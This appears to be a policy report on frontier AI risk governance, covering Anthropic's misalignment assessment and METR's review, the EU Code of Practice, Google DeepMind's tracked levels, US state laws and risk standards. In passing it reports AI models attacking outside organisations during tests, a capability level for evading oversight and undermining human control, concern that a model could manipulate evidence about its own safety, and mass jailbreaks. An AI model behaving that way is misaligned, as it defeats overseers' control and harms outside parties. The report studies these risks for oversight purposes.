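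For claim 3, Anthropic combines four lines of evidence: experience with earlier models, experience with adversarially designed training, an analysis of how it trained the current models, and tests of their behaviour. It considers severe, pervasive misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" on each line alone, but "very unlikely" overall. Whether the overall judgement is justified depends on how independent the four lines are. Suppose the initial probability of such misalignment is 10%, a safe model would always look safe, and a misaligned one would look safe on each line half the time. Four reassuring results would lower the probability to 0.7% if the lines are independent, but only to about 5% if a misaligned model that looks safe on one would look safe on all of them. Reactor analysts face the same problem with common-cause failures. Experience with earlier models is also reassuring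 only if someone would have noticed misalignment in them.

Claim 6 is the weakest assurance about safeguards, and it applies to the misalignment that would be hardest to detect. The overall argument therefore depends heavily on claim 3. If pervasive misalignment has a 1% probability and safeguards would stop 60% of the catastrophes it might cause, the remaining risk is at most 0.4%. If the probability is 5%, the same safeguards would leave a risk of up to 2%.

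Claim 7 raises a question that reviewers of the 1975 reactor study disagreed about, which is whether the analysts had missed any important paths to harm. METR pointed out that Anthropic's February report had missed one, because its argument about automated research overlooked the danger that AI could substantially accelerate research before it could do all the work. That gap was in a different threat model, but a gap in one part of a company's analysis is a reason to doubt claims that another part is sufficient.

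The August report also includes a review by Claude of the misalignment assessment, which covers Claude models themselves. Under Anthropic's own policy, once AI can automate research, assessors must consider whether AI systems have manipulated much of the key evidence. A model's judgment of its own safety is an obvious example of evidence that could be manipulated, though the model might well find errors that its developers missed.

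### METR's October verdict

METR published its assessment of this argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), on 20 October. The reviewers agreed, as their best guess, that the risk had been low in July, mainly because of the models' limited capabilities and less because of safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

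The last criticism is the most serious for a company that plans to publish such reports regularly. If an assessment would probably come out "low" whether the risk was low or high, repeating it adds little information. Suppose it comes out "low" 95% of the time when the risk is low and 70% when it is high. Someone who starts with a 20% probability of high risk should then lower it only to about 16% after a "low" result.

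An argument from limited capability also holds only until models become more capable, and faster progress shortens that time. If a model were a year's progress away from being able to sabotage its developer unnoticed, doubling the pace would cut the time to six months. METR's November review appeared 113 days after the cut-off date for the models it covered. At twice the earlier pace, Anthropic would have made as much progress in those 113 days as it used to make in more than seven months. Even if the review was right about the July models, it could offer little reassurance about the ones in use when it appeared.

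### What outsiders could check

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the risk report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and the reviewers changed no conclusions before publication. The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one, and these led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

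METR got better terms for later work. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessors, and that it would have no veto over publication of their risk analysis, according to the Japanese news article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). Anthropic could still redact confidential information from the November study, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

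METR freely published its main conclusions about risk, along with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Outsiders could redraw the trend in the public index, as dprkay did, but they could not check METR's reasons for attributing most of the continuing acceleration to AI, or its analysis of bottlenecks that might slow that acceleration, because Anthropic redacted both. That reasoning matters for the threshold, which requires AI to be a plausible cause, and for any forecast. METR added that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert with the same access might have reached a different conclusion.

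Anthropic has a serious reason for the redactions, since publishing the methods behind rapid progress could help competitors make the same progress with weaker safeguards. But *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) had argued in September that nobody can develop safety standards while they have to rely on opaque judgement. Cotra thought that talk of auditing was premature, because companies do not yet make structured claims that an auditor could clearly verify or falsify, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control.

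Anthropic's policy partly addresses this by requiring a full external review whenever a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and is "significantly redacted", meaning that it omits information a reader would need to judge the risk. The November declaration met the first condition, so the next significantly redacted report on such a model must go to at least one outside reviewer, whom Anthropic will ask to comment publicly within 30 days. The Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the choice of reviewer. However, everyone who decides whether a report is significantly redacted belongs to Anthropic's management or its governing bodies.

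The company's policy now guarantees the fully unredacted version to at least 200 employees, instead of to all staff with regular clearance as before. These employees can report concerns internally but cannot show the public what they have read. Mowshowitz supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena the company, so that legislators could see the complete METR study and the evidence behind it.

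## The European Union's Code of Practice

Under its own policy, Anthropic decides when a redacted risk report needs an outside reviewer. A developer that follows the European Union's code for general-purpose AI has less discretion, because it must give a regulator its full risk assessment, omitting only what national security laws prevent it from sharing. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) also sets out the steps a developer must take to get from a list of risks to a decision on release.

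### Coverage and enforcement

The code's Safety and Security chapter is for developers of models with *systemic risk*, a legal term for large-scale risks specific to the most advanced general-purpose models. The AI Act, the law behind the code, presumes that a model poses such risks if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The independent experts who drafted the chapter assumed it would apply to only 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement in *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the text.

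Signing the code is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign must still comply with the law by other means, as Mätzler explains in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The obligations took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can now demand information, evaluate models and order corrective measures, as Gao (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

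The office has few people for this work. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The code's drafters had recommended 100 for the office's AI safety unit.

OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face became public less than two weeks before the new powers took effect. According to Gao, Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the breach from a company's blog post. In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail about their models' attacks on outside organisations. By early December it was preparing formal investigations of both companies, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission said only that it was assessing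 the companies' replies.

The AI Act may not cover such accidents, because it exempts research and the breaches happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources thought the Commission could treat them as failures of risk assessment, but some legal experts doubted that the Act extended to them. The code is clearer, because signatories agree to assess risks throughout a model's life, including development before release. But a voluntary code cannot widen the law, so the Commission may find it hard to enforce the commitment to assess risks before release.

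### From a list of risks to a decision

A signatory must complete a full assessment before it puts a model on the market:

1. *Identify the risks.* Every signatory considers four risks that the code specifies: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation. It also looks for others that its model might pose, and writes scenarios for each.
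2. *Gather evidence.* Some of this is about the world outside the model, such as incident records, forecasts and interviews with experts. The rest comes from testing the model, for instance with red teams or uplift trials. Some tests must be open-ended, so that testers have a chance of finding behaviour they did not expect.
3. *Model each risk.* Analysts develop the scenarios into an account of how the harm would come about, using the best available methods.
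4. *Estimate* the probability and severity of the harm.
5. *Compare the result with acceptance criteria* that the developer has already set out in its safety framework.

The developer may proceed only if it finds both the individual risks and the overall risk acceptable. If it does not, or expects that they will soon be unacceptable, it must add safeguards, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, and repeat the assessment.

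The developer sends the results to the AI Office in a *Model Report*, which must justify the developer's decision and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. The office can later check whether those conditions have arisen. For example, if the justification depends on novices being unable to do a certain laboratory task, the developer would have to revise the report if novices succeeded in a trial. The developer generally has to update the reports for its most capable models at least every six months.

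### What the code accepts in place of data

The code's preamble invokes the precautionary principle for risks where the science does not yet permit a complete assessment. It therefore tells developers to consider where AI research and adoption are heading, as well as what current models can do.

A developer may give its estimate in words or numbers. The code's examples range from a single label, such as "moderate", to a table that pairs a range of percentages with a range of damage in euros. Words let a developer estimate a risk that nobody can calculate, but they can hide large disagreements. If one company thinks an attack has a 2% chance of happening in a year and another thinks 20%, both could report "unlikely" and fall into the same category.

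The code bases its acceptance criteria on capability thresholds, which it calls *systemic risk tiers*. Developers must define the tiers by what a model can do, and may add other measures, including risk estimates. Each tier must be measurable, and at least one must lie above the model's current level. Developers must also outline the safeguards they would need at each tier. Anthropic would have had difficulty meeting this requirement with its earlier policy, which left the safeguards for its higher levels largely undefined. Developers can use another kind of criterion for risks they identify themselves, but not for the four risks the code specifies.

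This leaves a gap between the fourth step and the fifth. A company must estimate the probability and severity of a harm, but it can set its limit as a capability tier, which doesn't specify how much risk is too much. The company must explain in writing why staying within its tiers keeps the risk acceptable. The gap is wider for overall risk. If four independent catastrophes each had a 1% chance of happening in a year, an analyst could calculate that the chance of at least one was about 3.9%, but there is no way to add a tier in biology to a tier in hacking.

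The code also requires a safety margin and names three kinds of uncertainty that it must cover:

- The model may improve after the assessment, for example when someone gives it better tools.
- The assessment may be wrong. Testers may have failed to draw out the model's full ability, or similar assessments may have proved inaccurate in the past.
- Safeguards may fail because someone gets around them or switches them off.

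The code does not specify how large the margin should be. A developer that took the second point seriously would keep a record of its predictions and how they turned out. Such a record is useful because some predictions have overestimated how much models would help novices in the laboratory.

The third point needs a different kind of margin because no test score measures it. If a company believes its safeguards stop 95% of harmful requests, it expects 5% to get through. If it plans for a worse case in which they stop only 80%, four times as many get through, and the release must still be acceptable in that case.

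### Google DeepMind's tracked levels

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) shows how a company might plan to act early. It is organised around *critical capability levels*. Each level is the minimum set of abilities a model would need to cause severe harm by one of the main foreseeable routes. In April 2026, version 3.1 added lower *tracked capability levels* so that the company could spot "potential less extreme risks sooner", according to an update to *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025).

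Google DeepMind has set two tracked levels so far, neither of them for hacking or manipulation. The first is for weapons. Like the critical level above it, it concerns help for people with low to medium resources, but it is for harm that is "significant but not severe". The second is for models that understand their situation and can get around basic oversight well enough that the company cannot rule out that they would significantly undermine human control.

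A tracked level marks the point at which a smaller harm becomes possible, and is not in itself a safety margin against a larger one. The framework provides that margin through a separate *alert threshold*, which should warn the company if a model might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a staff member at GovAI, makes the same distinction.

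Suppose, for illustration, that a critical level corresponds to a score of 80 on some test, models gain 5 points a month, the company does a full assessment every three months, and its testers may underestimate a model by 10 points. The alert threshold should then be no higher than 55, which is 80 minus 15 for three months of progress and 10 for possible underestimation. If progress doubled to 10 points a month, the threshold would have to fall to 40, or the company could assess its models every month and set the threshold at 60. Google DeepMind's framework allows both more frequent testing and a lower threshold if faster progress makes its "safety buffer" too small.

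The tracked level for weapons may still provide some extra margin. A model that can help people cause severe harm can presumably help them cause significant harm too, so it should reach the tracked level first. But, as the GovAI reviewer complains, the framework does not explain where significant harm ends and severe harm begins, and a large improvement could take a model past both levels at once. The tracked level for stealth has no critical level directly above it. The nearest critical levels concern how much AI speeds up AI research, which is a different ability.

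The framework addresses all three of the code's kinds of uncertainty but does not quantify any of them. The alert thresholds allow for later improvement, testers try to give a model the tools and computing power that users will have, and the assessment of remaining risk covers whether someone could circumvent the safeguards. However, when a model reaches an alert threshold, the company may move the threshold if it judges that the risk is acceptable and the critical level is still distant. That is sensible after a false alarm, but it makes the margin depend on the company's judgement at the point when applying the original threshold strictly would be most inconvenient for it.

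The framework also uses two baselines. For misuse, it defines critical levels by the harm a model adds to a world without generative AI. But when the company decides whether to release a model that has reached a critical level, it may consider similar models with weaker safeguards that are already public. This second baseline permits risk creep, since a company could recognise a model as dangerous and then release it because a rival had released a similar one.

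### Counting operations

The EU uses training computation to identify which models these rules apply to, with a threshold of 10^25 operations. California and New York use a threshold of 10^26. A developer can calculate a model's training computation before training starts, and no tester has to judge whether its help is "meaningful".

Training computation is only a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. Larger training runs have generally produced more capable models, but developers also find ways to get the same ability from less computation. If efficiency tripled every year, as in Anthropic's example of normal progress, an ability that takes 10^25 operations today would take about 10^24 in two years, putting the model well below the trigger. The count also excludes computation used after training, even though working longer on a problem often lets a model solve harder problems.

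A fixed threshold also covers more models as computing power gets cheaper. In July 2025 the EU threshold covered all the leading models, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025). The code's drafters warned that hundreds of models could exceed it within a few years, most of them far from the frontier. A company that now uses 10^24 operations and triples its computation every year will pass 10^25 in about two years, but the leaders will be well ahead by then. The drafters proposed raising the threshold, giving companies a quick way to contest the presumption, or adding criteria based on capability.

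Including a harmless model creates unnecessary work for its developer and for the AI Office's small staff, whereas missing a dangerous one means that nobody is legally obliged to assess it. That is an argument for a low trigger, provided that developers of plainly weaker models can get through the process quickly.

### California and New York

The two American laws rely mainly on disclosure. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026).

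| | EU code and AI Act | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | 10^25 operations | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Developer's yearly revenue | No minimum | Over $500 million for the fullest duties | Over $500 million |
| Safety framework | Sent to the AI Office without redactions | Published | Published |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days | 72 hours |
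| Maximum fine | 3% of turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation |

California and New York both require large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. New York gives them much less time to report and also requires them to register. California's law protects whistleblowers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) notes that California's frameworks must also cover models that a company uses only internally. An investigator in California could therefore show more easily than the European Commission that the law covers what happens before release.

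California law requires a company's framework to describe the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. The company chooses these thresholds. The law defines the harm as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A risk counts if it is "foreseeable and material", and the law sets no maximum probability.

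California can fine a company for violating its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues consider it legally unclear what counts as a violation. The penalty gives companies a reason to promise little, because a company that says only that it "may consider" pausing can hardly break that commitment, whereas anyone can see when a company fails to pause at a test score it specified. Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a compliance framework for these laws separate from their main safety policies. The GovAI reviewer thinks the separation was unnecessary and welcomes Google DeepMind's continued use of a single document.

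### Marks for twelve frameworks

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI assessed how much these documents commit companies to. They scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria derived from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance. Companies could score from 0% (no mention) to 100% (an exemplary commitment) on each criterion, and vague wording such as "we may consider" earned less than a firm promise. One researcher did the initial scoring for three of the groups and another did it for governance, then two more checked the scores for consistency.

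The median company scored 18%. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. A company that adopted the best existing commitment on every criterion would score 54%, which means companies could make up much of their shortfall by adopting commitments their competitors had already made. This was less true of risk analysis and evaluation, where such a company would score only 39%.

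Every company scored below 25% for defining its *risk tolerance*, the maximum risk it is willing to accept. Companies typically used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Missing data cannot fully explain these scores, because one criterion requires only a qualitative tolerance, such as a scenario the company would not accept, which a company can write without knowing any probabilities.

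The scores measure written commitments, so they are poor evidence about how safe a company is. A company could score well for clearly stating a threshold that was far too high, and one with careful but undocumented practices would score badly. Meta outscored Google DeepMind, 21% to 20%, because its framework was more explicit about threat scenarios and monitoring. AI Lab Watch, a project that also considers other evidence, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The study discloses that SaferAI had helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. The results predate Anthropic's 2026 policies and Google DeepMind's tracked levels.

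### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

The code obliges companies to fix their acceptance criteria in advance and justify them to a regulator, but it lets the companies choose the criteria. Critics of that freedom can point to xAI, whose draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking, and the final framework, published in August, left the thresholds out. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, thinks the chapter may indicate the norms that will shape expectations worldwide.

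One reply is that regulators lack the evidence to do better. Unlike aviation authorities, the AI Office has no accident record on which to base a limit. If it nevertheless capped the yearly probability that a model would lead to an epidemic at 0.1%, a company could still choose which estimate to use. Among the forecasters surveyed about the laboratory trial, a quarter put a similar risk far below 0.1% and another quarter put it far above. A company could meet the cap by consulting the first group, and nobody could prove its estimate wrong.

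That is a good argument against writing a single probability into law now, but a weaker one for leaving the decision to companies, which have much the same evidence and profit from releasing their models. Companies do know more about their models, but how many deaths or how much damage society should risk is not a technical question. California's legislators defined a catastrophe without waiting for data on how often one would happen. European regulators could similarly specify the harms companies must guard against at every tier, and leave the tests and scores to people who can revise them as models change.

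The AI Office could also use the code to gather some of the missing evidence. It receives frameworks and Model Reports from every signatory, so it can ask why one company's tier for biological weapons is higher than another's. Signatories must also forecast when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier they have reached. If a company predicts 18 months and reaches that point in six, the office learns, without waiting for an accident, that the company underestimates its own progress and needs a wider safety margin. Even an accurate forecast of a model's abilities, however, would not show how much harm people would do with them.

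## What standards bodies can take from established practice

Developers who follow the European code model risks, set acceptance criteria and keep a safety margin, but they choose most of the method themselves. In other industries, standards bodies specify such methods. They bring companies, officials and researchers together to agree on common methods, publish these as standards and review them every few years. The main international bodies for AI are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which write AI standards together. Companies follow these standards voluntarily unless a law or contract requires them to.

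### The existing standards

Five existing documents are the most useful starting points for frontier AI.

| Document | Written for | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 31000 | Any organisation | A process: set the scope and criteria, then identify, analyse, evaluate and treat risks |
| ISO/IEC Guide 51 | Authors of safety standards | Safety vocabulary, including *tolerable risk*, the risk that people accept in a given context under society's current values |
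| IEC 31010 | Anyone choosing a method | A catalogue of techniques, including event trees, fault trees and expert elicitation |
| ISO 14971 | Makers of medical devices | Safety risk management for a particular kind of product |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | Organisations that develop or use AI | Guidance on AI to read alongside ISO 31000, as OECD (2026) explains |

These documents define risk differently. ISO 31000 defines it as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which covers a company's lost sales and its unexpected gains. Guide 51 and ISO 14971 define it as the probability and severity of harm. Under the ISO 31000 definition, a developer could treat a dangerous model mainly as a threat to its own reputation. A frontier AI standard should therefore start from Guide 51, as Ziosi and colleagues did in their April 2026 review of open problems.

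Guide 51 also ranks the ways of reducing a risk. The maker of a paper shredder should first make the slot too narrow for fingers, then add a switch that stops the motor when someone opens the lid, and only then rely on a warning label, because switches can fail and people ignore labels. In AI, the closest equivalent to the narrow slot is removing dangerous material from the training data. Ziosi and colleagues report early evidence that this can reliably prevent a model from learning complex scientific subjects, though it works less well against simpler tendencies such as toxic language. Refusals and classifiers are more like the switch. In one public competition, participants found more than 60,000 successful attacks on models from seven companies.

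Some techniques in IEC 31010 need no failure data. In a *hazard and operability study*, a team takes each part of a process and asks what would happen if there were none of something, too much of it or too little. For a chemical plant, that might be the flow through a pipe. For an AI agent that can spend money, the team could ask what would happen if there were no approval, too much spending or too little logging.

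Other techniques in the catalogue, such as the risk matrix, need more care. A risk matrix sorts risks into cells by likelihood and severity. If "unlikely" means 1–10% and "major" means 100–1,000 deaths, the expected deaths from two risks in the same cell can differ by a factor of 100.

### Why the AI standards fit narrow systems

Standards committees largely developed ISO/IEC 23894 and related standards before general-purpose models became common. An assessor who follows them begins with the system's intended use. For software that looks for tumours in chest X-rays, the intended use establishes that the users are radiologists and the main harm is a missed tumour, and assessors can count the misses in a trial. A general-purpose model may draft letters for one customer and search for software flaws for another. Its developer can't list every use, and methods for anticipating misuse are still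 immature.

The standards also assign duties by role, such as producer, provider or customer. These roles overlap for general-purpose models. One company may both build a model and sell products that use it, and a customer who retrains the model becomes a kind of producer. A 2024 proposal to ISO noted that no standard defined the responsibilities of everyone involved in generative AI. It warned that giving people duties at a stage they do not control could be very inefficient.

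Assessors are also supposed to consider how well the existing safeguards work. Makers of X-ray machines can draw on decades of experience with shielding and cut-off switches, but many AI safeguards are only a few years old.

### The standards in progress

In October 2024, ISO and IEC members began voting on a proposed specification for generative AI risks (ISO/IEC, 2024). Its planned scope covers risk sources, analysis and controls, but does not mention capability thresholds. In April 2026, Singapore proposed an international standard for testing generative AI with benchmarks and red teams.

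European work is further along, but it covers what the AI Act calls *high-risk systems*, which are systems for sensitive uses such as recruitment. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, are writing standards that companies can use to meet the high-risk rules, according to the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025). In July 2026 the two bodies adopted a standard on quality management, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act* (2026).

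CEN-CENELEC's draft standard *AI Risk Management* (2026) uses the Guide 51 definition of risk and covers foreseeable misuse, including deliberate misuse. It requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk "but does not specify acceptable risk levels". But the process starts from a system's intended purpose, so a frontier developer could borrow its structure but would struggle with that first step.

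INCITS, an American standards committee, is writing a framework for the risks unique to frontier AI models, including cyber and biological threats, according to the American National Standards Institute's notice *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). The committee has invited companies, officials, academics and civil society to take part. The head of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, has publicly backed the project. Developers know the models best, but they also have an interest in mild requirements.

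The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a general AI risk framework in 2023 and a supplement on generative AI in 2024. The supplement calls for independent assessors in some circumstances and for monitoring after release. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a web page that NIST revised in September 2026, lists testing, guidelines and standards among the agency's activities. Terrill (2026) reports in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* that the US government has adopted "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", and the page's title reflects that change.

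Britain has chosen to develop good practice before formal standards. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) argues that progress has outpaced several ways of managing risk, especially now that risks appear during development. The institute plans to work with developers on practices that could later inform standards, and says it does not want to impose requirements. It also belongs to a ten-member international network that finished its first guidance on evaluation in July, according to the institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

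### Where company frameworks fall short

*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), a study led from Oxford University, compares the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta with the international standards. It finds that companies seldom explain why they set a threshold where they did. Anthropic was among the most explicit, saying that it had loosely modelled its safety levels on the US government's levels for handling dangerous biological materials. That explains why Anthropic uses a series of levels, but not why it assigns a particular capability to a particular level.

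The companies also did not make clear how a test result translates into severity and likelihood. Their frameworks rarely explain how to combine different kinds of results, such as a high score on a knowledge test, a mixed verdict from red-teamers and an uplift trial with a wide margin of error. Ziosi and colleagues could not tell whether equivalent levels for different dangers, such as weapons and automated research, represented similar amounts of risk.

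In some respects, the companies' practices went further than the standards. Several frameworks provide for incident reports and outside testing, which general risk standards rarely cover. Microsoft looks for early indicators of a dangerous ability and runs more thorough tests only if it finds them. Guide 51 gives detailed guidance on risk analysis but does not include this kind of quick first check.

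In their April 2026 review, Ziosi and colleagues sort the field's problems by cause, which helps show which ones a standards committee could fix. They attribute the uneven use of thresholds to poor implementation. Some companies treat a threshold as a reason to stop, while others treat it as a trigger for more safeguards, and companies often leave out the safety margins that regulators ask for. A committee could correct much of this by writing clear rules. But Ziosi and colleagues find no scientific consensus on how to keep capability tests valid as models improve, and a committee can't settle that question by voting.

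### Who decides what is tolerable

Aviation regulators limit each potentially catastrophic fault to one occurrence per billion flight-hours, a figure they derived from accident records. Serious accidents had been happening about once per million flight-hours, and faults in aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of them, or one per ten million flight-hours. The regulators assumed that an aircraft had about 100 possible faults of this kind and divided the total equally among them, which gives one per billion for each. The 100 was a round guess, but the reasoning is public, so an engineer with a better count can recalculate the limit.

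The British nuclear regulator sets two limits for the yearly risk of death, one in 10,000 and one in a million. When a risk falls between them, the operator must make it "as low as reasonably practicable", a rule known as ALARP. This means adopting a safety measure unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Suppose a measure would prevent 0.2 deaths over the life of a plant, and the regulator values preventing one death at £2 million, so the benefit is £400,000. The operator would probably have to pay for the measure if it cost £600,000, but not if it cost £40 million.

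The ALARP rule requires risks to be kept as low as reasonably practicable. It could help with AI because a developer can often show that a safeguard is inexpensive relative to the protection it provides without knowing the exact probability of a catastrophe. An upper limit on risk is still necessary, because a company could adopt every practicable safeguard and still have a model that is too dangerous to release.

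European transport regulators have another rule, which requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as the best existing one. This works when a new signalling system replaces an old one, but AI models often stay in use alongside their successors, and people can keep copies of open models indefinitely. The total risk can therefore grow even if each new model is no more dangerous than the last.

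The first gap listed in the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) is that Britain has not defined acceptable harms and risk thresholds for AI. The committee concluded that the government must make these decisions and be accountable to Parliament for them. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) similarly argues that governments should build on practices emerging in industry but keep authority over the requirements.

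Standards committees have the expertise to specify how a developer derives a threshold from a limit on harm, but no mandate to set the limit. A standard can leave the limit for a government to set. Until then, the developer should have to name the person who chose the limit and give that person's reasons.

### What a standard could require

A developer should give a written derivation for each threshold, as the aviation authorities did for theirs. The derivation is longer in AI because it goes from a limit on harm to a level of ability and then to a test score. The developer should state which steps rest on data and which on opinion. Where the evidence is too thin for numbers, the developer can explain in words which obstacle stops attackers today, how the model would remove it, and why the chosen test would detect that ability.

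Each derivation needs a named baseline. ISO 14971 allows the maker of a medical device to reuse the analysis of a similar device only after working out how the differences could affect the hazards. AI developers variously compare their models with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or a competitor's. A standard should require a baseline with a fixed date and a list of the tools available then. Developers could add a comparison with current models, but it should not replace the fixed one.

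The developer should use calibrated expert estimates for the steps that rest on opinion, elicited as in the reactor studies and weighted by Cooke's method. For AI, the calibration questions could include the outcome of a laboratory trial whose results are not yet published. The questions also need to be replaced often, because an expert who understood the models of 2024 may misjudge those of 2026.

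A *sensitivity analysis* shows how much a result changes when an analyst changes the inputs. Engineers and financial analysts commonly use it, often changing one input at a time. AI assessors should also change several inputs together, since an expert's errors are often related. They should test the structure of the risk model too, for example by assuming that attackers switch targets when defences improve. Planners for climate and disaster risks do something similar in *robust decision making*, testing each option against many possible futures.

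Aircraft designers build in a safety margin by making structures that can withstand 1.5 times the largest load they expect. An AI developer can't set a margin by dividing a score by 1.5, because a model with twice the score is not necessarily twice as capable. The margin should be based on past errors and expected progress, and a developer with no record of its errors should assume a wide one.

Precursor reporting comes from the nuclear industry. Voluntary AI incident databases have no common format. A standard could define which events to report, such as an agent leaving its test environment or a user getting past the safeguards for dangerous requests. Developers may need to report some details confidentially so that others can't copy a successful attack.

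ISO normally reviews its standards every five years, and IEC reviews can be 3 to 12 years apart. A developer that replaces its models every six months could release ten between two ISO reviews. Thresholds therefore need much more frequent reviews, and some events should trigger an early one. Anthropic and Microsoft already use signs of greater capability to trigger deeper assessments. A serious precursor or the result of a large trial should have the same effect. Each review can also include a useful task from IEC 31010, comparing predicted outcomes with actual ones.

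IEC 31010 also calls for independent checking, but gives little guidance on how to make it independent. In many early AI audits, the developer chose and paid the auditor, defined the scope and could sometimes block publication. Ziosi and colleagues collect several remedies, including pooled funding, rotating auditors from a regulator's list, and a legal right to publish critical findings. People reviewing AI models also need deeper access than the public has. Studies suggest that testers who see only a model's answers miss some risks, but giving outsiders access to its internals creates security risks.

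### A sample threshold record

A developer could put these items in a short record for each threshold. The example below is for a model that might help criminals hold hospital networks to ransom in one country. All the figures are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Limit on harm | An average of 20 successful attacks a year, from the health ministry |
| Baseline | 200 attempts a year with a 5% success rate, using the tools of 1 January 2025 |
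| Threshold | The model raises the success rate to 8%. The developer expects it also to raise attempts to 250 a year, and 20 ÷ 250 = 8% |
| Test | People of average skill use the model against 100 simulated hospital networks. Each 10 points of score adds an estimated 0.5 points to the real success rate, so the threshold is a score of 60% |
| Evidence | Police and hospital reports for the baseline; ten specialists, weighted by their answers to 20 checkable questions, for the other estimates |
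| Sensitivity | Changing one input at a time gives thresholds from 40% to 80% |
| Safety margin | Start from 40%, then subtract 10 points for underestimating the model and 5 for progress before the next monthly test |
| Action level | At 25%, limit hacking help to approved defenders |
| Precursors | Any break-in at a hospital with the model's help, even if staff stopped it; any test in which the model reached a real network |
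| Review | Every six months, and within 14 days of a precursor, a 10-point rise in score or a change of a quarter in the baseline |
| Independent check | The regulator's chosen reviewer repeats the test and derivation, and may publish any disagreement |
| Forecast | About 16 successful attacks a year if the model scores 25% without safeguards |

The sensitivity results come from changing three estimates.

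| Estimate | Main value | Range | Threshold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year with the model | 250 | 225 to 280 | 78% to 43% |
| Success rate without the model | 5% | 4% to 6% | 80% to 40% |
| Rise in success rate per 10 points of score | 0.5 points | 0.4 to 0.75 points | 75% to 40% |

An action level of 25% allows for an error in any one of these estimates. If all three were at the dangerous end of their ranges, attacks would reach the limit at a score of only 15%. A reviewer should ask how likely the errors are to occur together, and the developer might choose a lower action level. The table also shows where better data would help. Hospitals could narrow the range for the baseline by reporting failed attacks, which would be easier than finding out how well a simulation predicts real ones.

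The record leaves out some possibilities. Criminals might target small clinics instead of hospitals, or switch to another company's model once the developer restricts its own. The developer should list such omissions so that readers know the calculation is incomplete.

### Speed, immature methods and paperwork

Standards take years to write. Work on the European risk management standard began in April 2024, before OpenAI released GPT-4o, according to the project page for DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the German edition. The German public consultation closed in November 2026, after the release of GPT-6 Astra. Because of the delays, the European bodies adopted exceptional measures in October 2025. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) lists among them a small group to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The aim was to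 have the standards ready by the end of 2026.

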